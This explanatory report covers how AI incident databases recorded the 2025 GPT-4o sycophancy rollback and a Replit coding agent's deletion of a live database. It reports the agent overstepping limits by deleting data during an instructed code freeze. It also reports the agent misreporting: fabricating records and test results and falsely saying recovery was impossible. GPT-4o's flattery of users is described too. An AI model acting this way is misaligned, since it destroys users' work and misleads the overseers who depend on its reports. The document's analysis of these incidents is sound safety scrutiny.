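# How AI incident trackers recorded the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the Replit database deletion

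## How an AI incident tracker turns news into a record

An AI incident tracker is a public database or monitor that records harmful or worrying events involving AI systems. The idea comes from older safety fields. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) traces the database back to the CVE program, a public list of software vulnerabilities. The database itself cites aviation, where decades of learning from accidents have made flying one of the safest ways to travel. Air crash investigators can examine the wreckage, but the people who run AI trackers work mostly from news reports, which they turn into pages with a title, a summary and a set of coded fields.

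Two very different episodes from 2025 went through this process. In April, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, restoring an earlier version because the update had made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them excessively. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In July, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. The agent, a language model that can write code and run commands itself, deleted the database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. It then generated fake data and a false statement that restoring an earlier copy was impossible.

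### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation chartered to advance it. Anyone can submit an article to the database, and its *About* page encourages people to do so even if they are unsure whether an event qualifies. The page also lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who resolve submissions and maintain entries.

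The public *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how an article becomes a numbered entry. Its second version is dated 1 October 2026, more than a year after the Replit deletion. This version keeps the first version's basic distinctions, so it explains the structure of a 2025 entry well enough, but some of its detailed rules may not have existed when the editors wrote that entry.

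A submitted article first becomes a report. The submitter enters its web address, title, authors, publication date and complete text, and marks it as describing either an incident or an issue. Editors may remove menus and advertisements but may not paraphrase or tidy the text. Each report gets its own page. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), for example, is report 5577, and its page links to the entry it supports.

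The editor then decides whether the report describes a qualifying event. Atherton and McGregor give five questions for this, and the answers must establish a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source good enough to support the essentials. For the causal question, they recommend a "but-for" test: would this particular harm probably have happened in much the same way without the system? The system need not be the only cause or even the main one.

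Before creating anything new, the editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. A second article, a lawsuit or a company's apology normally joins the first entry as a further report. If there is no match, the editor opens a new numbered entry and writes its fields:

- **Title.** Concise, in the past tense, naming the system or company where the evidence allows and stating the harm.
- **Description.** Usually one neutral paragraph of about 500 characters, covering the event, the part AI played, the harm and any important immediate response.
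- **Incident date.** The day of the event if a source establishes it, otherwise the day harm first occurred. The publication date of an article is the last resort.
- **Alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.** Who built or supplied the system, who put it to use in the setting, and who suffered or nearly suffered.
- **Implicated systems.** The product or model, paired with a broader class such as "AI coding assistants".
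- **Editor's note.** An optional line on an unusual date, a disputed classification or a later development.

The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as Incident 1152. Atherton edited the entry, which dates the incident to 18 July 2025 and cites five reports, all from online news outlets. Atherton and McGregor rank a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice or a company disclosure, above press coverage when choosing an entry's first source. Incident 1152 has no such document, so any statements from Replit or its customer come from press reports.

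The party fields of the same entry show how loose some of this coding is. Six names fill the roles of alleged developer and alleged deployer, and only one of them, Replit, is a company. The others are the agent itself and various classes of software, so the entry literally lists the agent as its own developer and deployer. Under the 2026 rules, products belong among the implicated systems, and Atherton and McGregor list products misplaced in the developer field as a high priority for cleanup. They also define a deployer to include anyone who intentionally used the system in the real-world setting. By that definition, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr who was working with the agent, could also count as a deployer, but the entry lists Lemkin only among the harmed.

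Outside groups add their own classifications alongside the editors' fields. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, independently code each incident they take on, and colleagues review the result. Incident 1152 has no CSET codes. Its only codes come from the MIT taxonomy, which covers types and causes of risk, and are labelled "Machine-Classified".

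### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates most of this process, including collecting and coding news, in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the current method, which has been in use since November 2024 and so covers both 2025 episodes.

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out those that seem irrelevant based on a summary, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but the OECD does not state which version the monitor runs on.) The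 models then repeat both steps on the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and coded fields from three articles. The system picks the articles from three different outlets, based on each outlet's rank in its own country. It then compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describe the same event.

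The pipeline runs daily on events between one and four days old, and it writes each summary once, when the entry is published. The OECD warns that articles appearing after the four days are likely to become a separate event. A correction published a week later will therefore leave the original summary unchanged, and may produce a second entry with a different account.

AIM's entry on the Replit deletion, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), has a short summary followed by a paragraph on why the monitor labelled the event an incident or hazard. Both are tagged "AI generated". The coded fields below them list the OECD principles at stake, industries, affected stakeholders, harm types, business function and the AI system's task. Some other entries also list a level of autonomy.

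AIM publishes reasons for its labels, and AIID does not. The only editor's note on AIID's Incident 1152 points to a similar case and doesn't explain why the event was admitted. Still, AIM's reasons need careful reading. The one for Replit cites "significant harm to property and business operations", but the OECD's definition, which covers property, has no general category for disrupted business. It also reads as one judgement on one text, while the methodology describes a vote among articles, so it may be a justification written for the label that doesn't show how the label was chosen. Several reasons on AIM's front page also refer to two further options, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that are not among the three classes in the methodology. "Complementary information" covers updates on past incidents and responses to them, so an article mainly about a company's corrective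 action could be put there and never become an incident.

The OECD's current methodology gives no test results for the GPT models, so it is hard to know how often they get the label right. The OECD's *Event Registry data* does give results for the classifier it used before November 2024. It scored 90% on detecting incidents, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and only 57% on assigning the type of harm. The OECD also says it does not independently verify the accuracy of the third-party information in AIM.

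### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) is an independent public-interest collection, which the AI Incident Database's *Related Work* page credits to Charlie Pownall. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later opened to the public. People can submit incidents through a web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. AIAAIC promises to review each submission against the criteria in its user guide, which suggests that people make the decisions. In a 2022 comparison in *Why We Need to Know More*, AIAAIC recorded a description, year, country, sector and operator, while the AI Incident Database had room for details such as the system's level of autonomy.

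The MIT AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, takes all its raw reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and classifies them with a language-model pipeline built by Arcola AI. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page reports 1,600 classified incidents. The main argument for using models is the volume of reports. AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* page adds that automatic coding makes it possible to apply a new taxonomy to old cases.

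The MIT team has begun to test how good the codes are. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently coded ten incidents from the raw reports, then resolved their differences to produce a benchmark for eight language models. The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, cause and broad risk domain. At first, four of the eight did worse than chance on risk levels under the EU's AI Act. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on everything.

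That result is encouraging, but the team measured the improvement on the same ten incidents it had used to rewrite the instructions. With so few cases, recoding one moves some scores by ten percentage points. The human baseline is also low, so a model can match the experts on severity without being especially reliable.

### What counts as an incident

Three of the trackers have their own idea of what belongs in the collection. The MIT tracker inherits AIID's.

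| Term | Wording | Harm it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system | Harm, or a near miss that something outside the system stopped |
| AIID issue | An alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" | None so far |
| OECD incident | An event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment |
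| OECD hazard | An event in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" | None so far, but a plausible route to one of the same harms |
| AIAAIC entry | "Incidents and controversies driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation" | No fixed minimum in this wording; a controversy can be enough |

The AIAAIC wording comes from the welcome page of its public spreadsheet. AIAAIC says on its submission form that it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm, but also in cases where a system's lack of transparency contributed to a backlash.

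The two larger trackers differ most on near misses. Atherton and McGregor describe a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. AIID counts this as an incident because an outside intervention prevented the injury. If the robot had detected the fault and shut itself down, the event would usually not qualify. Under the OECD's wording, neither version is an incident because nobody was harmed, though the first would presumably be a hazard. Adding up "incidents" from the two collections therefore combines events counted under different definitions.

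The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is in some ways broader in practice than its definition suggests. In November 2026 it listed as an incident a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes. The OECD's published reason treats the harm as having materialised, even though the professor later got the files back. An AIM entry dated 19 October 2026 classes warnings by Elon Musk and other industry leaders about future superintelligent AI as a hazard, although no system had done anything in particular. The AI Incident Database (AIID) excludes forecasts and speculative scenarios without an event by default. It treats even a demonstrated weakness, such as the finding that slightly altered street signs can fool image classifiers, as only an "issue" until somebody exploits it.

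Atherton and McGregor add specific thresholds for chatbots and agents. Because a false or offensive answer is not an incident by itself, editors should look for something concrete, such as a person who relied on the answer, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or an unauthorised action. Under their rule on service outages, a large number of affected users does not substitute for harm either. For agents, editors should describe the authority the system actually exercised, and the first example listed is deleting files. The loss of a production database easily meets these thresholds, while a change in a chatbot's manner towards millions of people meets them only if a source documents how it affected someone.

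### Why entries use "reportedly"

In the title of Incident 1152, the Replit agent "reportedly" executed destructive commands, and the word appears three more times in the description. This wording is house style, because AIID's governing principle is to record publicly documented allegations without adjudicating every factual claim. Atherton and McGregor therefore prefer "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" when the evidence is a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event, or a court or regulator makes a formal finding, the title may directly state what was admitted or found.

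"Reportedly" thus indicates where a claim came from but is a poor guide to how doubtful it is. The word can be applied to both well-documented and thinly sourced events. It may also cover claims of unequal strength in one sentence, such as that a database disappeared, which its owner can check, and why the agent deleted it, which the owner can only infer. AIM has no comparable convention. In its summary of the Replit case, it states as fact that the tool ignored instructions, deleted the database and fabricated data, although this summary also derives from press articles. A reader comparing the two entries might conclude that the OECD had confirmed what AIID merely suspected, when neither had investigated the case.

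### What the counts measure

Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the highest AIID incident number was 1618 at the end of July 2026. The number of live entries may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reported that the collection held just over 750 incidents in 2024. AIM is more than ten times larger than AIID, and the OECD's front page listed about 19,027 incidents and hazards by mid-November 2026.

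The OECD's methodology gives AIM's daily intake as around 10 entries in one place and 30 in another. AIM's front-page total rose from about 18,489 entries to about 18,912 in the three weeks to 10 November 2026, which suggests roughly 20 a day. AIID's editors added 148 in May, June and July combined, about as many as AIM adds in a week.

Much of AIID's growth depends on what a few people choose to look into. Atherton submitted 902 new incidents, according to its contributor list, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named person. Atherton acknowledges that clusters of entries "partly reflect what was researched and processed" in a given period. For example, reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new entries concern that small country. This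 doesn't show that such incidents are unusually common there, but the search preserved cases that international outlets had ignored.

The delay between an event and its entry in the database also varies. Incident 1569, which concerns an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a user's delusions, is dated 28 March 2025 but was added only in the summer of 2026. Because of late additions like this, a count of incidents from spring 2025 would have been lower a year ago than it is today.

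The editors choose from events that the press has already selected. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language coverage to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. They caution against reading incident counts as safety rates without measuring how widely people use the systems, and against treating a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened. AIM doesn't depend on two editors, and its feed reaches well beyond the English-speaking world, but it relies even more heavily on the news. The OECD subtitles it an "automated media discourse monitor". The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage. The OECD reports that incidents have lately drawn more media attention while shrinking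 as a share of all AI news.

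## What was publicly known about the two episodes

Public knowledge of the GPT-4o update comes mostly from OpenAI, which published two explanations within a week of withdrawing it. OpenAI could examine its own training and tests, but neither post reproduces a conversation with the model. The main source on the Replit deletion is the customer, Jason Lemkin, who wrote about the project on X almost daily and attached screenshots of the agent's messages. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that he did not publish the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

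### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of OpenAI's two explanations, describes how the company makes such an update. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

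The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI expected a subtle change and didn't announce it. The company watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. The rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

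According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that if a user claimed the actor Brian Cox was sending them secret messages in the last season of *Succession*, the model would agree and praise their cleverness for noticing. Goedecke presents this as something anyone could have typed, and the contrived subject suggests a deliberate test rather than a sincere belief. Such a test is good evidence of how the model answered, but not that anyone was harmed, which would require a user who meant what they wrote and acted on the reply.

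OpenAI's account of the cause changed within days. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called that post "relatively thin" and compared OpenAI's longer second post to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a system failure.

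In the second post, dated 2 May, OpenAI described several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

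Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data before. But the first post describes this feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so what was new in April may have been a separate reward signal built on the data.

### How an added reward can favour flattery

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose a user writes that they are about to quit their job and put their savings into an idea they had last night. The model produces two answers, a candid one that lists the risks and a flattering one that calls the plan brave. Three signals rate them on a scale from 0 to 1:

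- The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5.
- The thumbs signal, which predicts what users will approve of, gives them 0.4 and 0.9.
- A further new signal, perhaps for up-to-date facts, gives both 0.6.

The total reward is a weighted average of the three ratings. For example, the total for the candid answer in the last row below is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.62.

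| Change | Weights (primary, thumbs, further) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 0, 0 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| Add thumbs signal only | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | **0.68** | 0.62 |
| Add further signal only | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | **0.74** | 0.53 |
| Add both | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.62 | **0.65** |

A developer who tested the two additions separately would approve both, because the candid answer still wins each time, but the flattering answer wins when both are in place. The thumbs signal has the same weight in the last row as in the second, and the further signal favours neither answer. The result changes because the two additions together reduce the weight of the only signal that favoured the candid answer.

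The real process was more complicated. Neither post gives OpenAI's actual reward weights, and the changes to memory and data may not have worked through rewards. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's general manner gradually, by making one kind of answer slightly more likely over a great many prompts, rather than by picking a single winning answer.

### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

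OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Before a release, it runs safety evaluations and offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Internal experts also spend time talking to the model. In A/B tests, a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results. For this update, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model.

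Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company's research on related issues such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

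The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, and it lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests. A model that had learned to flatter users could therefore be expected to do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which had good metrics, even though a few experienced testers felt uneasy about it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

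OpenAI's account of these points is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored. Its explanation of the cause calls for more caution, because OpenAI called it an "early assessment" only four days after starting the rollback, and outsiders couldn't inspect the training data and test results behind it.

The public account is least detailed about the consequences. OpenAI said that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, which is at best an upper limit on how many talked to the updated model during the few days it was available. It did not give the actual number. The company acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can cause distress and raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it did not identify anyone this update had harmed.

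OpenAI withdrew the faulty version, but most of its other remedies were promises. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let some users try updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first post, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback and to let users choose among several default personalities.

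### The Replit deletion, day by day

Lemkin's project was an experiment in "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want in plain language and leaves most of the programming to an AI system. Gil writes in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin aimed to build a working app in 30 days. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. No published account establishes which model issued the destructive command.

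Lemkin was enthusiastic about Replit at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a blog post of 12 July 2025 in which Lemkin described building a prototype in a few hours. A few days later, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app they had ever used, despite more than $600 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan.

By the fourth day, Gil writes, the agent had already begun overwriting the app on its own initiative, generating fake reports, inventing people and replacing real database entries with false ones. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the fourth day to 13 July and the eighth to 17 July. On the eighth day Lemkin complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". Lemkin wrote that it had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and had given false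 results for a unit test, a small automatic check that one part of a program works. At Lemkin's request, the agent also wrote an apology to the Replit team, which Lemkin found full of half-truths.

Lemkin had by then told the agent to stop changing things. The agent's later messages refer to a directive in a project file, replit.md, which forbade any more changes without explicit permission. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. According to *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from Lemkin's company SaaStr, the freeze was only a written request, and Replit had no means of enforcing it. The agent also had direct access to live data, because Replit used a single database for both development and production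 (the version real users depend on). SaaStr admits that it had never imagined the two would be the same.

Lemkin's repeated warnings are a well-known part of the story, but it isn't clear exactly what they covered. SaaStr links eleven all-caps warnings to the freeze. The Register reports that Lemkin mentioned them in a video that also covers how the agent created fictional people.

Lemkin announced the deletion on X on Friday 18 July, but the day it happened is less certain. A post from that date, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), is headed "Day 9" but describes the previous day, which ended with the agent deleting the production database. Gil accordingly places the deletion on day eight, while *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) places it on day nine. The data probably disappeared late on 17 July or overnight.

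Lemkin noticed because a batch job, an automatic process that works through many records at once, had failed. Athrappully quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent had again claimed its unit tests had passed, and that the truth came out only when Lemkin pressed for an explanation. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent first reported vaguely that the database now appeared empty and that "something happened" since Lemkin's last session. It later admitted to running a database command without permission and put the loss at 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

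When Lemkin asked about restoring an earlier copy of the database, the agent replied that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed all previous versions. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. The agent's reply was a misreport, a false statement by a system about what it did or what can be done about it. LatestLY dates Lemkin's post about the rollback to 18 July and The Register to 19 July. The Register also dates earlier posts a day later than TechTarget does, which a time zone difference could explain.

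Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, and Gil also credits Lemkin. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish-language blog post, quotes an article that credits Replit with the recovery, based on an exclusive interview with the company's chief executive. Both versions could be partly true if Lemkin used a restore function that Replit maintained.

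The chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on Sunday 20 July. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, called this "unacceptable", and listed several fixes:

- Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, and was working on staging environments, where developers can try out changes before they go live.
- The agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, so Replit would force it to search the company's knowledge base.
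- Users could already restore a whole project from backup with one click.
- A planning mode would let users discuss a project with the agent without risking their code.

Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reported, a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

Replit launched the separation of databases in beta that Monday, according to Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*, and Replit's later documentation describes the two kinds of database as running on different infrastructure. Enforcing the freeze was harder. After the database had been restored, Lemkin reported another violation of the freeze within seconds of posting about the problem. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would fully enforce a freeze.

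The seriousness of the loss is also debatable. Runtime describes an isolated case in which no actual user data was harmed. The Stack calls "production" a rather grand word for a quickly built pet project, and notes that Replit's introductory documentation plainly said its rollback covered database changes. But the agent had direct access to the live records and deleted them against instructions. The rollback made the loss temporary, but Lemkin might never have tried it after reading the agent's advice.

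### Whether the invented data came first

The reported dates indicate that the agent was fabricating data several days before it deleted the database. Gil writes that it was inventing people and false entries by day four. Lemkin's complaint about fake data and test results on 17 July, which both TechTarget and Athrappully report, came before the announcement of the deletion. The Register also places the fake data and false test results before the deletion. Much of the coverage instead presents the fake data as a cover-up of the deletion. SFist, for example, reports that the agent deleted the database and then tried to hide this by fabricating reports and user data.

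After the deletion, the agent made false statements, including that the database could not be restored and, by Lemkin's account, that unit tests had passed. These statements and the vague first report of an empty database are the evidence for any claim that the agent concealed the loss.

The 4,000 fictional people are harder to date. They come from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. The Register mentions the video after its account of the deletion but doesn't say when the records were created. According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), Lemkin says in the video that the agent was lying "all weekend" after he had worked 80 hours the previous week. This seems to fit the weekend after the deletion better than the project's first weekend, which came only a few days after it began. But the 4,000 records could equally be among the invented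 people Gil reports by day four. Neither article shows that the agent created them to replace the lost data.

Whether the agent began inventing data before or after it deleted the database affects how to interpret the failure. Inventing data afterward to hide the deletion would look like self-protection, whereas filling gaps with false data from the first week would be a persistent reliability problem that the deletion only made widely known.

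### Why "I panicked" is weak evidence

The most quoted line of the episode is the agent's statement that it "panicked" when it saw an empty database. Lemkin observed that the records were missing, the batch job failed and the rollback worked. Masad, whose company ran the service, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. The command, the order of events and the motive come from the agent's messages. The number of lost records also came from those messages at first, but SaaStr later repeated it in its own account, after it had recovered the data and could count the records.

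A language model writes each reply from the text it has been given, including the user's questions and its own earlier messages. It answers questions about its motives the same way, by producing words that fit the conversation. This doesn't guarantee that the answer describes the computation that led to the earlier action. People who break something important often say they panicked, so a model may say the same whether or not anything like panic took place.

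Much of the agent's confession also came from Lemkin's questions. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked whether it had deleted the entire database "without permission during a code and action freeze". In LatestLY's account, the agent's answer repeated this almost word for word. Lemkin later had it rate its own conduct, and it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. Goedecke infers from the thread that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent until it admitted fault, and argues that a model's earlier messages strongly influence its next one. By that reasoning, an agent that has just called itself a failure is likely to keep describing itself that way. Goedecke bases this argument on how language models work and doesn't test it with an experiment, but the agent's repetition of Lemkin's wording is consistent with it.

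The agent's explanation also has an internal problem. In the messages that 80 Level quotes, the agent said it ran `npm run db:push`, which normally applies the table structure defined in a program's code to its database, because the database already appeared empty. It said it thought the command was safe because Drizzle, the software that manages this process, had reported "No changes detected". But if the records were already gone, the command can't have removed them, and if there were no changes to make, it should have had little effect. Perhaps an earlier action had emptied the database, or perhaps the first queries wrongly came back empty and the command then destroyed real data. The agent's apology doesn't establish which happened, but a log of the commands and their results could.

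The agent's other statements are also hard to trust. It was wrong about the rollback and, according to Lemkin, about the tests. It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a project Lemkin had been building for nine days, although the contacts in the database may have taken longer to collect. Lemkin later told Fortune that they should have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, and would then have found it was wrong. Masad confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin probably meant that the data was not permanently lost.

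The same caution applies to the agent's confessions of dishonesty, which it produced under questioning. Cybernews quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose", and Gil reports that it described itself as "lazy and deceptive". Masad's simpler explanation for the false advice about the rollback is that the agent didn't have the relevant documentation. That would explain why it didn't know about the feature, but not fully why it claimed to have destroyed every earlier version. The agent may have made up that detail without intending to deceive.

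The agent's messages are still useful as leads. An engineer can look for a named command in a log, and any reasoning the agent wrote down before acting would be better evidence than an explanation it produced afterwards. But repeating the agent's claims as findings can spread errors. Athrappully, for example, wrote in an article of 23 July that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although the rollback had succeeded several days earlier.

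### Nine aspects of a full account

A complete entry on either episode would cover nine aspects, including those on which the public evidence is incomplete.

| Aspect | GPT-4o update | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions | Deleted live data; had already invented people, reports and test results |
| Instructions in force | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | A written freeze barred changes without permission, but no technical control enforced it |
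| Later statements | OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, which quote no account from the model | The agent first wrote that "something happened", then confessed, and wrongly ruled out restoring the data |
| Model and version | GPT-4o, in the version released on 24–25 April 2025 | Replit's agent, running on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Cause | Probably several training changes that together weakened the primary reward signal | Direct access to a database shared by development and production; the exact trigger is unresolved |
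| Number exposed | An unknown share of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | One customer, with records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies |
| Detection and missed tests | Early usage and user feedback revealed it; offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and none tracked sycophancy | A failed batch job and Lemkin's questions revealed it; the agent had claimed that unit tests passed |
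| Harm and recovery | Possible distress, with no injured person identified; the model rollback took about 24 hours | Temporary loss of the data and disruption of the project; the database rollback worked |
| Fix | A changed system prompt and the model rollback, then promises of sycophancy tests and stricter launch rules | Separate databases, better access to documentation and a planned chat-only mode; no true freeze |

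## Why the GPT-4o rollback is hard to find in the records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the Replit deletion as Incident 1152 but apparently has no entry for the GPT-4o update, even though OpenAI publicly admitted that failure and explained it at length. Sycophancy appears often in AIID and in the OECD's monitor (AIM), mostly in entries about people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed. Those entries describe what happened to the person and leave out the update, in some cases correctly, because the harm happened before the update.

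### What the searches found

AIID publishes roundups that list its new incidents by number and title. Atherton's roundup for April and May 2025 covers the weeks when OpenAI released and withdrew the update, but no title from Incident 1008 to 1084 concerns the release or the withdrawal. Nor does any title from Incident 1091 to 1361, which run to the end of January 2026, or from 1471 to 1592, from the summer of 2026, for a total of about 470 titles without a match.

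An entry could still exist outside those ranges, mainly among Incidents 1362 to 1470 or those added since August 2026, because AIID often adds events long after they happened. AIID also indexes entries by system. On 3 December 2026, its *GPT-4o* page listed at least eleven incidents, five of them outside those ranges. None concerned the update, but the page would not include an entry tagged only with "ChatGPT". Two web searches on 6 December 2026 also found no AIID entry on the rollback.

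The evidence on AIM is weaker. Five web searches on 6 December found no AIM page about the update, but they did not use AIM's own search tool. As of early December, the OECD counted about 19,565 incidents and hazards in AIM, and a language model writes their titles, so a page on the rollback could exist under an unexpected title.

Two searches for an AIAAIC entry on the same day returned no AIAAIC pages at all, so they don't show whether an entry exists. The MIT tracker takes its reports from AIID, so if AIID lacks the update, the MIT tracker presumably does too.

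AIID therefore probably has no entry, and it is unknown whether AIM or AIAAIC has one. That leaves no text to compare with the nine aspects of a full account. But AIID and AIM have both recorded other events that resemble the update in some way, which help test possible reasons for the update's absence.

### Whether an entry needs a victim

The most obvious reason the rollback is hard to find is the lack of a victim. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms, and OpenAI did not identify anyone the update had hurt.

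Gerken reported in the BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication. The reply reportedly included the words "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on the case. The user was anonymous, and the post doesn't establish whether they stopped their treatment or became ill as a result. AIID's 2026 editorial guide calls for something concrete, such as a person who relied on a chatbot's answer, so an editor could reasonably reject this report.

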